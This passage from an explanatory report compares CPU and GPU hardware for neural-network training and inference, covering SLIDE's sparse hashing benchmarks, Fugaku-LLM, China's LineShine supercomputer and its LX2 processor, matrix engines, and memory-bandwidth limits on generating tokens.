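They tested the program on Amazon-670K and two other datasets. On WikiLSHTC-325K, the network predicts the categories of Wikipedia articles, and on Text8, a simple language model predicts the words next to a given word. The networks had between 101 and 249 million parameters. The table shows training speed relative to TensorFlow on a V100, so a value above 1 means the CPU server was faster.

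| Program and server | Amazon-670K | WikiLSHTC-325K | Text8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow, 48 cores | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| TensorFlow, 112 cores | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Original SLIDE, 48 cores | 0.79 | 1.03 | 2.6 |
| Original SLIDE, 112 cores | 1.1 | 1.4 | 4.7 |
| New SLIDE, 48 cores | 3.5 | 2.0 | 9.2 |
| New SLIDE, 112 cores | 7.8 | 4.2 | 15.5 |

The original SLIDE did much worse on Amazon-670K than it had in 2019. On 48 newer cores it was slower than the V100, and with 112 cores it was only slightly faster. One difference was the batch size. Daghaghi and colleagues measured precision, the share of test cases in which the network's first choice is correct. The first study's batches of up to 256 examples reached only about 32%, even with TensorFlow, so they used batches of 1,024, which reached more than 35%. The 2019 result therefore depended on settings that were not the best for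 accuracy, although the rewritten program also won with the better settings.

The 2021 paper's abstract reports a speedup of "up to 7x" for the new version of SLIDE over the old one on the same CPU. But *Compute governance* presents this as a further gain over the GPU and bases its estimate of earlier AI timelines on it. SLIDE's measured speed was 2 to 15.5 times the GPU's, for one unusual kind of network.

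### Was the GPU working properly?

The first two rows of the table are the most suspicious. They show ordinary dense training, the job that suits GPUs best, and yet the V100 was at most 27% faster than a CPU server. One pass through the Amazon-670K training set of 490,449 examples takes about

6 × 86 million × 490,449 ≈ 2.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP

in the output layer. At the V100's peak of about 14 trillion FLOP/s for 32-bit numbers, that is 18 seconds of arithmetic. The 5.5 hours that the GPU needed in 2019 would have been enough for about 1,100 such passes, whereas Daghaghi and colleagues reached their best precision in "a few epochs", meaning a few passes. Utilisation is always below 100%, and updating so many weights takes time as well, but the gap is so large that the GPU probably spent most of those hours on something other than multiplication.

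Daghaghi and colleagues say they used the GPU software unmodified. They tried Nvidia's automatic 16-bit mode, but it did not help because the software could convert less than 10% of the operations. They did not try to run SLIDE's algorithm on a GPU. Their experiments show that a carefully tuned sparse program on a CPU can beat a standard dense program on a GPU. This comparison is biased towards the CPU, the reverse of the bias Lee and colleagues found in earlier comparisons.

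Price is a weaker objection. Kirchner noted that the first study used high-end CPUs and that the set-up was no cheaper than a GPU. But on Amazon-670K, even the untuned SLIDE needed only eight of the 44 cores to match the V100. Many companies also have CPU servers already, so the price that matters to them is that of the servers' spare time, as it was for Google in 2012.

Both studies used a single GPU, while companies train large models on many. CPU servers can be combined too, and Chen and colleagues expected this to work well because each example changes few weights, so the machines have little data to exchange. Lakshman, Pranav and colleagues, from Shrivastava's company, later reported that training speed rose almost in proportion to the number of CPU machines in a cluster.

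Daghaghi and colleagues also argue that CPUs have an advantage in memory. A V100 holds at most 32 gigabytes, while a single CPU server can have 3 terabytes, enough to hold the data structures needed to train a model like GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter language model of 2020. In theory, one server could therefore train such a model. However, training GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which would take the 128-core Xeon of 2025 described above 38 years at the peak speed of its matrix engines. To finish in a year, a sparse algorithm would have to eliminate more than 97% of the arithmetic without slowing down the rest.

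The most serious limit is the kind of network SLIDE was tested on. A commenter under Kirchner's post pointed out that recommendation models should be among the worst cases for a GPU because their data is extremely sparse. The commenter added that much larger recommendation systems, such as Persia, designed for up to 100 trillion parameters, still relied on GPUs alongside CPUs. Kirchner replied that SLIDE was "probably a dud".

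### Would a custom chip win anyway?

Another commenter argued that even if sparse algorithms replaced dense ones, this would not favour CPUs for long. SLIDE's inventors had compared a sparse algorithm on a general-purpose chip with a dense algorithm on a chip built for dense work. They had not tested a sparse algorithm on a chip built for sparse work, which the commenter expected to be faster than either. On this view, AI developers would rely on CPUs only if the new algorithm needed so little computation that ordinary chips were sufficient, and they had no better option. They could lack a better option in the one or two years before a custom chip was ready, or under a treaty that banned such chips.

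A reply in the same thread used cryptocurrency mining as a counter-example. Miners earn coins by solving computational puzzles, and custom chips provide most of Bitcoin's computing power (Biryukov and Khovratovich, 2017). Designers of later currencies therefore chose memory-hard puzzles, in which memory speed matters more than arithmetic speed. According to the reply, years of strong financial incentives had typically produced custom chips only about three times better than ordinary hardware at such puzzles, whereas a custom chip for video compression might be 10,000 times better than a CPU. Custom chips save the most when they can omit the circuitry that manages branches and irregular steps, but an algorithm full of such steps still needs that circuitry.

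The defender of custom chips then retreated to a more modest claim, explaining that "much better" had meant perhaps ten times better and applied to algorithms that matter for advanced AI, which probably contain plenty of parallel work. Puzzle designers had set out to defeat custom chips, so their success is weak evidence about algorithms that nobody designed for that purpose.

SLIDE resembles both kinds of program. Like a memory-hard puzzle, it spends much of its time waiting for memory, and a custom chip cannot easily make ordinary memory faster. But it also processes every example in a batch separately, so a parallel chip can work on many examples at once. Resistance to custom chips also doesn't imply an advantage for CPUs, since Ethereum's puzzle was memory-hard and its miners mostly used GPUs.

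A threefold gain would also be worthwhile for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on computation. Meta has since built custom chips for recommendation, the field where SLIDE succeeded. According to The Next Platform's *Meta Buys Rivos To Accelerate Compute Engine Engineering*, Meta reported in 2025 that its MTIA 2i chip cut the total cost of running certain recommendation models by 44% compared with Nvidia GPUs. The comparison covers only trained models and excludes CPUs, so it does not show how SLIDE would compare. It does show that a large company found a custom chip worthwhile even for models whose huge data tables suit GPUs poorly.

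### From recommendations to language models

In SLIDE's test networks, nearly all the arithmetic was in the output layer. A large language model also has an output unit for every token in its vocabulary, but that layer is a small part of the model. In the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 3, it has 128,256 units with 8,192 weights each, or about 1.05 billion parameters, 1.5% of the total. Eliminating that layer's arithmetic would hardly reduce training time.

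Hashing would make a real difference only if it worked inside the transformer, especially in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and hold about 80% of LLaMA 3's parameters. That is harder for two reasons. First, many current models use activation functions that make a unit's output small but seldom exactly zero, so skipping units changes the result. Second, tokens in a batch can activate different units. If each token activated a random 0.5% of the units, 1,000 tokens would together need more than 99% of them, and the computer would have to read almost all the weights. It could still skip most of the arithmetic, but the remainder would no longer form the large, regular multiplications that accelerators and matrix engines perform well.

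In 2021 Beidi Chen, who led the work on *SLIDE*, published MONGOOSE with Shrivastava and others. It learns its hash functions from the data and rehashes only when the weights have changed enough to justify it. In tests on recommendation and language modelling, it was up to 6.5 times as fast as earlier hashing methods. *Deja Vu*, a 2023 paper by an overlapping group, applied sparsity to language models that were already trained. It used small extra networks to predict which parts of the model would matter for the next token and skipped the rest, which more than halved the response time of Meta's OPT-175B on GPUs. Mixture-of-experts models are also sparse, but the blocks of parameters they activate are large enough for an accelerator to process efficiently. Sparsity has thus reached the largest language models mainly in forms that suit accelerators.

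Shrivastava commercialised the CPU version. He founded ThirdAI in April 2021 with Tharun Medini, a former student and co-author of *SLIDE*, according to InnovationMap's *Houston artificial intelligence startup raises $6M in seed funding*. The company's software, Bolt, extended sparse training to models with billions of parameters. InnovationMap also reported the company's claim that its technology could make computing 15 times faster, close to the Text8 result, the most favourable in the table. Shrivastava told TechHQ that "people haven't seen what CPUs can do". ThirdAI offered its software to businesses that wanted to run chatbots or document search on their own machines, without sending data to an outside service.

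In September 2023, ThirdAI (2023) announced BOLT2.5B, a language model with 2.5 billion parameters, and called it the first generative large language model trained only on CPUs. The company said that customers could adapt it to their own data on ordinary CPUs within minutes. This is the clearest evidence that the approach reached language models at all, but it came in a press release, and the model that ThirdAI chose for comparison was GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019. GPT-3, already three years old by then, had 70 times as many parameters as BOLT2.5B. (The ThirdAI that raised $3 million in February 2026 is a different company, which Entrepreneur India's *Deeptech Startup ThirdAI Bags USD 3 Mn to Expand Operations* (2026) says two other founders started in 2024.)

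Some hobbyists have tried to reduce the computation needed for CPU training by means other than hashing. *CPU-Trained Language Model Outperforms GPU Baseline After 40 Hours* reports on FlashLM, in which most weights can take only three values, so additions and subtractions can replace most multiplications. Its fifth version trained for 40 hours on a CPU and predicted text better than its GPU-trained baseline. This version has 29.7 million parameters, about an eightieth as many as BOLT2.5B.

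## Training large models on the CPU-only supercomputers Fugaku and LineShine

SLIDE and its successors made CPUs competitive by skipping most of the arithmetic. The alternative is to do all of it on a very large number of CPUs, as Google did in 2012. Teams in Japan and China have since trained models with billions of parameters this way on Fugaku and LineShine, two supercomputers without GPUs. An important difference is that Fugaku's processors have only vector instructions, while every core in LineShine has a matrix engine.

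### Fugaku-LLM

Fugaku, at the RIKEN research institute in Kobe, led the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, from June 2020 until an American machine with GPUs overtook it in 2022. Each of its 158,976 nodes contains one A64FX, a 48-core Arm processor that Fujitsu designed for scientific work, and 32 gigabytes of fast memory. In May 2024, Fujitsu, RIKEN, the Tokyo Institute of Technology and several partners released Fugaku-LLM, a language model with 13 billion parameters. They had trained it from scratch on 13,824 of the nodes with 380 billion tokens of text, about 60% of it Japanese. By the standard rule, this took

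6 × 13 × 10⁹ × 380 × 10⁹ ≈ 3 × 10²² FLOP,

or about a tenth as much as GPT-3.

*Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025) lists a peak of 2.1 exaFLOP/s (2.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s) for all of Fugaku in 16-bit arithmetic. The 13,824 nodes are 8.7% of the machine, so their peak was about 0.18 exaFLOP/s, the same as 185 H100 GPUs at 990 trillion FLOP/s each. This comparison favours Fugaku, because its A64FX processors support only the older of the two common 16-bit formats, which overflows easily during training, and they run at half the speed in 32-bit arithmetic. The nodes' 32-bit peak equals the 16-bit peak of only about 94 H100s.

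A GPU user could therefore have done the job in two weeks with 64 H100s, which fit in eight servers, at 40% utilisation. Fugaku also needed much more electricity. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) gives Fugaku's power as 28.3 megawatts, or about 178 watts per node, so 13,824 nodes draw around 2.5 megawatts. At 700 watts each, 185 H100s draw 0.13 megawatts, and perhaps twice that with their servers and cooling. Fugaku therefore uses about ten times as much power per unit of peak speed, partly because the A64FX is several years older than the H100.

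The software took considerable work. The team had to port Megatron-DeepSpeed, a framework many groups use to spread language-model training over GPUs, to Fugaku. They also rewrote the library that multiplies dense matrices, which made the calculations about six times faster, and tripled the speed of communication over Fugaku's network. Nvidia's customers get equivalent libraries with the hardware.

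Fugaku-LLM averaged 5.5 out of 10 on the Japanese version of MT-Bench, a test in which another language model grades answers to open-ended questions. The developers reported that this was the best score of any open model trained from scratch on data collected in Japan. It scored highest in humanities and social sciences, at 9.18. The model was respectable for its size, but a month earlier Meta had released the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 3, which was trained with about 200 times as much computation. Training LLaMA 3 on all of Fugaku at 20% of the machine's 16-bit peak would take nearly six months, during which the machine would be unavailable for the scientific work Japan built it to do.

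Fugaku-LLM is nevertheless good evidence of what CPUs can do, because the A64FX has no circuits built only for neural networks. The project shows that ordinary vector processors can train a useful language model if someone has many thousands of them and can rewrite the software.

### LineShine and its LX2 processor

LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen, took first place on the TOP500 in June 2026. *SC'26 recap* (Lockwood, 2026) reports that the list did not change in November. China built LineShine almost entirely from domestic parts, which US export controls cannot cut off. *A Deep Dive On China's "LineShine" All-CPU, Exaflops-Class Supercomputer* (Morgan, 2026) reports that the Shenzhen centre designed the machine's processor, the LX2, with Huawei.

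LineShine has 22,680 nodes, each with two LX2s, and each LX2 has 304 Arm cores, for a total of 13.8 million cores. Every core has both a vector unit (Arm's SVE) and a matrix engine (Arm's SME). The matrix engine takes a column of numbers from one matrix and a row from another, and multiplies every number in the column by every number in the row. If each list holds 16 numbers, one instruction forms 256 products from 32 inputs, whereas a vector instruction forms 16. The engine adds the products to running totals in its own storage, then moves on to the next column and row. Each input is used in many products, as it is when programmers cut matrices into tiles.

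The LX2's memory also resembles a GPU's. Its package includes 32 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor that deliver about 4 terabytes a second. The H100's memory is slower, at 3.35 terabytes a second, but larger, at 80 gigabytes. The LX2 also has 256 gigabytes of ordinary server memory outside the package. *CerebroSim* (2026), a study that simulated a brain on LineShine, explains that programmers can choose which data to put in the fast memory. They often have to choose, because a large model does not fit in 32 gigabytes.

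For the TOP500 ranking, LineShine ran High Performance Linpack (HPL), a benchmark that solves a large system of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. Dongarra, a co-founder of the ranking, reports that it reached 2.198 exaFLOP/s, about 80% of its peak, while drawing 40 to 42 megawatts. A second benchmark, HPL-MxP, solves the same kind of problem mostly with 16-bit numbers and then refines the answer. LineShine reached 7.92 exaFLOP/s on it, 3.6 times its HPL speed. Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, notes that American supercomputers with GPUs run HPL-MxP 9 to 11 times as fast as HPL.

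This is because the LX2's peak speed only doubles each time the length of the numbers halves, from 60 trillion FLOP/s at 64 bits to 121 trillion at 32 bits and 241 trillion at 16 bits. Makers of AI accelerators devote a far larger share of the chip to arithmetic on short numbers. One Chinese accelerator, used in a machine described below, goes from 33 trillion FLOP/s at 64 bits to 470 trillion at 16 bits, a 14-fold increase. LineShine therefore performs best in traditional scientific computing and loses its lead in the arithmetic that most developers use to train language models.

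The next table compares 16-bit speed and power. The figures for AMD's MI300X and the memory speed of Nvidia's B200 come from *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). The A64FX's power figure is for a whole node, while the others are for the chip alone.

| Chip | Type | 16-bit peak (trillion FLOP/s) | Watts | Billion FLOP/s per watt | Memory speed (terabytes/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
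| A64FX | CPU, no matrix engine | 13 | 178 | 74 | 1.0 |
| LX2 | CPU with matrix engines | 241 | 690 | 350 | 4.0 |
| Xeon 6980P | CPU with matrix engines | 262 | 500 | 520 | 0.8 |
| H100 | GPU | 990 | 700 | 1,410 | 3.35 |
| MI300X | GPU | 1,307 | 750 | 1,740 | 5.3 |
| B200 | GPU | 2,250 | 1,000 | 2,250 | 8.0 |

The LX2 does nearly five times as much 16-bit arithmetic per watt as a Fugaku node, but the B200 does 6.4 times as much as the LX2. Even the Xeon beats the LX2, at least on paper. The LX2 lags partly because its designers wanted strong 64-bit performance, which takes up space and power. Its manufacturing process may also contribute. Dongarra could not establish which process the LX2 uses, but China's most advanced processes trail those of TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips. The whole gap therefore should not be attributed to using a CPU.

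### What LineShine can train

One team has used LineShine to train an Earth-observation model with 6.3 billion parameters, and reached 1.54 exaFLOP/s. That is 14% of the machine's 16-bit peak of 10.9 exaFLOP/s, or 28% of its 32-bit peak of 5.5. Epoch AI's typical range for large training runs is 30–50%. *AERIS* (2025) describes training a weather model on Aurora, an American supercomputer with 63,744 Intel GPUs. That run sustained roughly 10 exaFLOP/s, or about 35% of Aurora's 16-bit peak of about 29. The two models differ, so the comparison is loose, but LineShine had a lower peak and used a smaller share of it.

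Even so, at 1.54 exaFLOP/s, LineShine would finish the 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP needed to train the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 in 47 days, almost as quickly as the 8,960 TPUs in the earlier example. A CPU-only machine could therefore have trained a very good language model of 2024 in a reasonable time, if language models run on it about as well as the Earth-observation model did.

By a rough estimate, this training would use about 12 times as much electricity on LineShine as on B200s. At 42 megawatts, LineShine would use about 48 gigawatt-hours over 47 days. B200s at 40% utilisation would use about 2 gigawatt-hours, or about 4 with their servers and cooling. The 12-fold gap is larger than the gap between the chips because LineShine's utilisation is lower.

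By Epoch AI's estimates, the largest models of 2025 took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy all of LineShine for two years. LineShine's peak 16-bit performance equals that of about 11,000 H100s, whereas Matsuoka reports that Anthropic has leased a single site, Colossus 1, with more than 200,000 accelerators. LineShine ranks first on the TOP500 but is small by the standards of commercial AI, so its rank doesn't show that CPUs have caught up in AI training.

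Nobody is known to have trained a frontier language model on a CPU-only supercomputer. Dongarra's account of LineShine's uses covers climate forecasts, drug screening, earthquakes, turbulence and a simulated brain. Many of these uses involve neural networks, but none is a language model. An earlier Chinese attempt used the new Sunway supercomputer, which also relies on its own many-core processors instead of GPUs. BaGuaLu, software presented in 2022, ran training there for a mixture-of-experts model with 14.5 trillion parameters at just over 1 exaFLOP/s, about 18% of the machine's 16-bit peak. The project demonstrated speed and scale but did not produce a finished model that could compete with GPT-3. Parameter count is a poor guide to the capability of a mixture-of-experts model trained on few tokens.

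### The same network on CPUs and on accelerators

Comparing LineShine with GPU machines on different models leaves a lot of room for error. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer to a controlled test. It reports the same training on LineShine and on the China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer (CNIS), which has 45,056 GPU-like accelerators.

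The network predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the forces between them. Chemists can then simulate a material without solving the equations of quantum mechanics at every step, which would take about a hundred times longer. The training data contained 473 million arrangements of atoms. The network is a mixture of experts. Its largest version has 11.5 billion parameters and uses 2.9 billion of them for each input.

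| | LineShine | CNIS |
|---|---|---|
| Processors used | 40,960 LX2 CPUs | 45,056 accelerators |
| 32-bit peak (exaFLOP/s) | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| Speed in training (exaFLOP/s) | 1.20 | 1.05 |
| Utilisation | 24% | 36% |
| Speed per processor (trillion FLOP/s) | 29 | 23 |

The CPU machine was 14% faster overall, and each CPU did about a quarter more work than each accelerator. This is the best result for CPUs in any of the large-scale comparisons so far. Both machines did the same kind of work, unlike in the SLIDE tests, and the test used standard dense arithmetic on a network with billions of parameters.

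Number format explains much of this result. Zhou and colleagues used 32-bit numbers throughout the calculations, because a simulation of atoms becomes unreliable if small errors build up in the forces. At 32 bits, an LX2 peaks at 121 trillion FLOP/s and the accelerator at 65.5 trillion. At 16 bits, the accelerator is faster, with a peak of 470 trillion against the LX2's 241 trillion. If both machines could switch to 16 bits and keep the same utilisation, CNIS would run at about 7.5 exaFLOP/s and LineShine at 2.4. Utilisation would probably fall, since memory could not supply data fast enough, but CNIS would very likely still be faster. Most language-model training uses 16-bit or shorter numbers, so the result does not apply to it.

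Memory bandwidth also helped the CPUs. The LX2 can read its fast memory at 4 terabytes a second, more than twice the accelerator's 1.8. That matters because this network gathers data about each atom's neighbours in an irregular order. A newer Nvidia GPU would have far more bandwidth than either chip.

LineShine trained with batches of up to about 15,000 examples and CNIS with up to about 4,000, which complicates the comparison of their speeds. Larger batches keep more processors busy, but the network often learns less from each example. Zhou and colleagues found that increasing the batch from 512 to 4,096 examples raised the final error in energy by less than 10%. Increasing it to 15,000 could raise the error more, in which case some of LineShine's extra speed would be wasted. They trained only the smallest version of the network, with 1.1 billion parameters, to completion, and used the larger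 ones to measure speed.

The CPUs again needed special software to reach this performance. On a GPU, PyTorch (the most widely used deep-learning software) can send data to other chips while it calculates, but its CPU version lacks this feature. The team imitated it by assigning 32 cores in each group of 38 to arithmetic, five to communication and one to the operating system. They also wrote code that copies the matrices for the next calculation into the fast memory while the cores work on the current one. Together with improvements that both machines shared, these changes made LineShine five times faster, while tuning made CNIS 2.9 times faster. Without tuning, CNIS would have been roughly 50% faster than LineShine. The result therefore depended on software effort as well as chips, as it did when Lee and colleagues compared tuned and untuned CPU code in 2010.

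The team also changed the network to suit the hardware. An earlier version used a form of attention that needed fewer operations but broke them into small pieces, which matrix engines handle badly. They replaced it with standard attention, which needs more arithmetic but does it in large, dense multiplications. Hooker's hardware lottery thus also applies to CPUs with matrix engines, since a designer who wants LineShine's full speed has much the same reason to choose dense networks as one who uses GPUs.

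### "Do We Still Need GPUs?"

Dongarra, Torsten Hoefler of ETH Zurich and Satoshi Matsuoka of RIKEN published a pair of papers in 2026 titled "Do We Still Need GPUs?". According to Matsuoka's summary, they argue that computing should move towards general-purpose CPUs with matrix engines that use both HBM and ordinary memory. He considers LineShine the first machine of this kind to lead the TOP500, and traces the design back to Fugaku's A64FX.

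The technical argument for CPU-only machines is that the features that made GPUs faster do not require a separate chip. If every CPU core has a matrix engine and the CPU's package includes HBM, programs no longer have to copy data between a CPU and a GPU or be split between two kinds of processor. Dongarra expects this to be most useful in science, where one project may alternate between a simulation, a neural network and an analysis of the results. LineShine also scored about 22 petaFLOP/s on HPCG, a benchmark dominated by irregular memory access, while El Capitan, the American GPU-based machine it displaced, scored 17.4. This supports the claim that a CPU can gain matrix engines without becoming worse at other work.

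Matsuoka also makes an economic argument for the design. Memory prices rose steeply in 2026, and he estimates that memory now makes up 40–50% of the cost of an accelerator's parts. An LX2 has only 32 gigabytes of HBM, a sixth as much as a B200. But it also needs 256 gigabytes of conventional memory, for which he reports that contract prices rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026. China is protected from these prices mainly because it makes its own HBM, and it would be equally protected if it put that HBM in GPUs. The argument helps explain why China might choose this design, but it gives others less reason to do so.

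He also points out that the LX2 uses the standard Arm instruction set and can run PyTorch, whereas Nvidia's GPUs depend on CUDA, the company's own programming system, which makes it hard for customers to switch to other chips. Zhou and colleagues' experience suggests that this advantage is real but easy to overstate. Their program ran on LineShine without CUDA, but at a fifth of the speed it reached after specialists had rewritten the slowest parts. Dongarra also reports that a new attention program for the LX2 was on average 13.6 times as fast as earlier ones, a gain large enough to suggest that the earlier programs were poor.

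Matsuoka describes LineShine as a few years behind on the measures that matter for AI, with memory that is generations older than the latest HBM. On HPL, it performs 52 billion FLOP/s per watt, less than El Capitan. He writes that it is "not yet evidence of superior AI-inference economics", but that it shows the approach to be "real at national scale". The evidence supports his claim that the approach is feasible. Whether specialised chips are necessary or only convenient is a harder question, because a buyer who could have either kind of chip would pay several times as much for electricity to do 16-bit training on CPUs like LineShine's.

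The plans for Fugaku's successor are the clearest objection. RIKEN selected Fujitsu and Nvidia to design FugakuNEXT, and is aiming for a peak on the scale of a zettaFLOP/s (1,000 exaFLOP/s) in AI calculations. *The Convergence of HPC AI and Quantum* (Matsuoka, 2025) describes the plan, which combines Nvidia GPUs with a Fujitsu CPU called Monaka-X that has Arm's matrix engine. Lockwood lists targets for 16-bit matrix arithmetic of 1.5 exaFLOP/s from the CPUs and 150 exaFLOP/s from the GPUs. RIKEN, the institute with the most experience of training on CPUs, thus expects to get 99% of its AI computing power from GPUs, even though its new CPU will have matrix engines. RIKEN chose its partners before LineShine appeared, so it was not judging the LX2, but its engineers knew from Fugaku that a CPU-only supercomputer was possible and still decided against building another.

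*Matrix Engines for High Performance Computing* (2020), which Matsuoka co-authored, had already questioned whether scientific programs multiply enough matrices to justify putting matrix engines in general-purpose processors. The study surveyed software packages, benchmarks and records of past supercomputer jobs. It found that many programs spend little of their time on dense matrices, so the case for the engines was modest. LineShine's programmers have since worked around this by rewriting other calculations as matrix multiplication. Dongarra reports that this method can use more than 40% of the matrix engines' capacity, even for problems such as fluid flow that programmers do not usually write in that form.

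### Is a CPU with a matrix engine still general-purpose?

Matrix engines are spreading because large matrix multiplications require a lot of arithmetic for each number fetched from memory. NHR PerfLab Seminar's *Why Matrix Processing* (2025) calls this "the architect's dream" and lists IBM's POWER10 and POWER11 server processors among the chips that now have matrix engines.

AMD's ordinary CPUs do not yet have matrix engines, but that will probably change. Intel and AMD, which together design nearly all the CPUs in PCs and most of those in servers, agreed in 2026 on a common design called ACE. According to the TechSpot article *Intel and AMD are teaming up to make x86 CPUs better* (2026), its purpose is to run AI more efficiently on their processors. Lam and Nockert (2026), in *Is x86 ready to ACE it?*, explain that ACE builds on AMX, the matrix engine that Intel already sells. AMX has a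 set of registers that hold small blocks of a matrix and a unit that multiplies the blocks. Intel designed AMX so that other units could use the same registers, and ACE adds the first such unit. No chip with ACE existed when they wrote in July 2026. According to Ferreira (2026), in *Intel and AMD's new ACE CPU extensions*, the new design should do more matrix multiplication for a given amount of power and chip area.

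By the usual definition, a chip like the LX2 is a general-purpose processor. It runs an operating system and ordinary programs, including those with many branches, without another processor to direct it, which a GPU cannot do. But nearly all of the speed that makes the LX2 interesting for AI comes from its matrix engine, a circuit that does one thing. *Extreme-Scale Atomistic Simulation of Real-Temperature Magnetic Skyrmion Dynamics by Coupled Spin-Lattice Modeling* (2026) attributes the chip's 64-bit peak to the matrix engine, not the vector unit. Most of the 16-bit peak of Intel's Xeon also comes from its matrix engines. Morgan suggests thinking of both chips as "a kind of hybrid CPU-GPU complex" without the graphics.

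Specialised hardware has become a standard part of CPUs before. In 1980, Intel sold the 8087, an optional chip that sped up floating-point arithmetic. In 1989, it built the same function into the 486 processor, and today people regard a floating-point unit as an ordinary part of a CPU rather than an accelerator. If ACE succeeds, matrix engines may become just as ordinary. People would then be able to train networks on standard CPUs much faster than now, but only because those CPUs would include hardware designed for neural networks.

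LineShine is therefore strong evidence against the need for a separate accelerator chip, but not against the need for matrix engines. Fugaku is a better test of whether matrix engines are needed, because it has none. The LX2 is also a custom processor that a state supercomputing centre commissioned for its own machine, not the commodity hardware that Kirchner had in mind. Most CPUs on the second-hand market have no matrix engine.

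A rule on AI chips that covered only GPUs and TPUs would miss the LX2, which is a CPU, while one that covered every chip with a matrix engine would include recent phones and laptops. US export rules issued in 2023 instead set thresholds for performance. A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits, and a score of 4,800 or more puts a data-centre chip in the most restricted class. By Dongarra's figures, the LX2 performs 960 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 7,680, so it would count as an advanced AI chip under these rules.

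## Running trained networks on ordinary processors

Training the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 would take LineShine's 13.8 million cores about seven weeks, but a single desktop computer can run a finished model of that size. *Bitnet.cpp* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports about five tokens a second on the CPU cores of an Apple M2 Ultra, a workstation chip. That is fast enough for one person reading a reply, whereas training must process trillions of tokens before the model is useful.

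### The memory limit on a single reply

A language model's active weights are too large for a processor's internal caches, so the computer has to fetch them all from main memory for every token it writes. Its speed therefore cannot exceed

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the active weights.

A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits (half a byte) each, takes up 4 gigabytes. A laptop that reads 100 gigabytes a second from memory can read all the weights 25 times a second, so it can generate at most 25 tokens a second. Arithmetic is less of a constraint than memory speed. At 2 FLOP per parameter, 25 tokens a second require 0.4 trillion FLOP/s, less than a quarter of what Chen and Chen measured on eight ordinary cores.

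Wang and colleagues observed this limit on an Intel desktop chip, where text generation stopped getting faster beyond four threads because four already used all the memory bandwidth. Real programs also run slower than the formula allows. A 7-billion-parameter model at 4.5 bits per weight occupies 3.9 gigabytes. On an Intel laptop chip with a bandwidth of just under 100 gigabytes a second, it generated 9 tokens a second, while the formula allows up to 25. That is still faster than human reading speed, which Microsoft's web page for *bitnet.cpp*, the software Wang and colleagues describe, gives as 5–7 tokens a second.

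Long conversations lower the limit. The computer keeps a record of the earlier tokens, called the key-value cache, so that it does not have to reprocess them for each new one. In the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3, the cache takes about 0.13 megabytes per token. After 8,000 tokens, the computer has to read an extra gigabyte for every new token, and the limit drops from 25 tokens a second to 20.

A GPU's advantage for a single user also comes mainly from its memory bandwidth. The B200 can read 8 terabytes a second from memory, which limits it to 2,000 tokens a second on the same model. Generating tokens at that rate would use 1.4% of its peak arithmetic throughput.

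### Why serving many users favours accelerators

A company with many users can use that idle arithmetic capacity, because a chip that has fetched a weight once can apply it to the next token of every waiting user. Large matrix multiplications are efficient for the same reason. The table gives upper limits for the 8-billion-parameter model, based on the peak speeds and bandwidths in earlier sections and ignoring the key-value cache.

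| Processor | One user (tokens/s) | Users needed to keep the arithmetic busy | All users together (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop CPU | 25 | 5 | 116 |
| Xeon 6980P, vector instructions | 200 | 5 | 1,000 |
| Xeon 6980P, matrix engines | 200 | 82 | 16,400 |
| B200 | 2,000 | 70 | 140,600 |

With one user, the B200 is 10 times as fast as the Xeon, whether or not the Xeon uses its matrix engines. With many users, the difference again depends on the chips' peak arithmetic speeds. If each customer wants 25 tokens a second, the Xeon could serve 40 people with vector instructions or about 650 with matrix engines, and the B200 could serve about 5,600, although the users' caches would fill its memory well before that. An accelerator is therefore more useful to a company, which can sell nearly all of the GPU's capacity, than to someone running a model at home, who has little use for 2,000 tokens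 a second.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* works through a realistic case, a rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. Kimi is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its weights for each token, but the users in a large batch need different experts, so the rack has to read all 500 gigabytes of weights at every step. That takes 0.87 milliseconds regardless of the number of users, and each user's cache adds only about 0.0005 milliseconds. By these figures, the rack needs 0.92 seconds to write 1,000 tokens each for 100 users and 1.3 seconds to do the same for 870, producing 8.7 times as much text in 1.4 times the time. Beyond about 870 users, arithmetic limits the rack's speed, and larger batches don't increase its output further. With prompts of 25,000 tokens instead of 8,000, the rack reaches that point at 130 users, because reading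 longer prompts takes much more computation.

Speculative decoding also uses spare arithmetic capacity. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass through its weights. Epoch AI estimates that this raises a data centre's total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2. It helps only if the chip has capacity to spare, and most CPUs have much less than a GPU.

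CPUs also gain from batches, especially if they have matrix engines. *Inference Acceleration for Large Language Models on CPUs* (2024), by the makers of a commercial program for this purpose, reports that handling 100 requests with the program raised the output of a 3-billion-parameter model on an Intel server from 9 to 168 tokens a second, and that two Xeons produced 668 tokens a second with this model, against 511 for one Nvidia A100 GPU. The GPU figure is suspiciously low. At 16 bits, the weights take 6 gigabytes and the A100 reads about 2 terabytes a second, so its memory speed would allow over 300 tokens a second for a single user and many times that for a large batch. As with SLIDE, a well-tuned CPU program seems to have been compared with a GPU that was mostly idle.

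SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes GPUs as less suited to inference that requires extremely fast replies for individual users, such as live speech. It says OpenAI and other leading laboratories are considering chips from Cerebras and Groq as alternatives, but these are even more specialised than GPUs.

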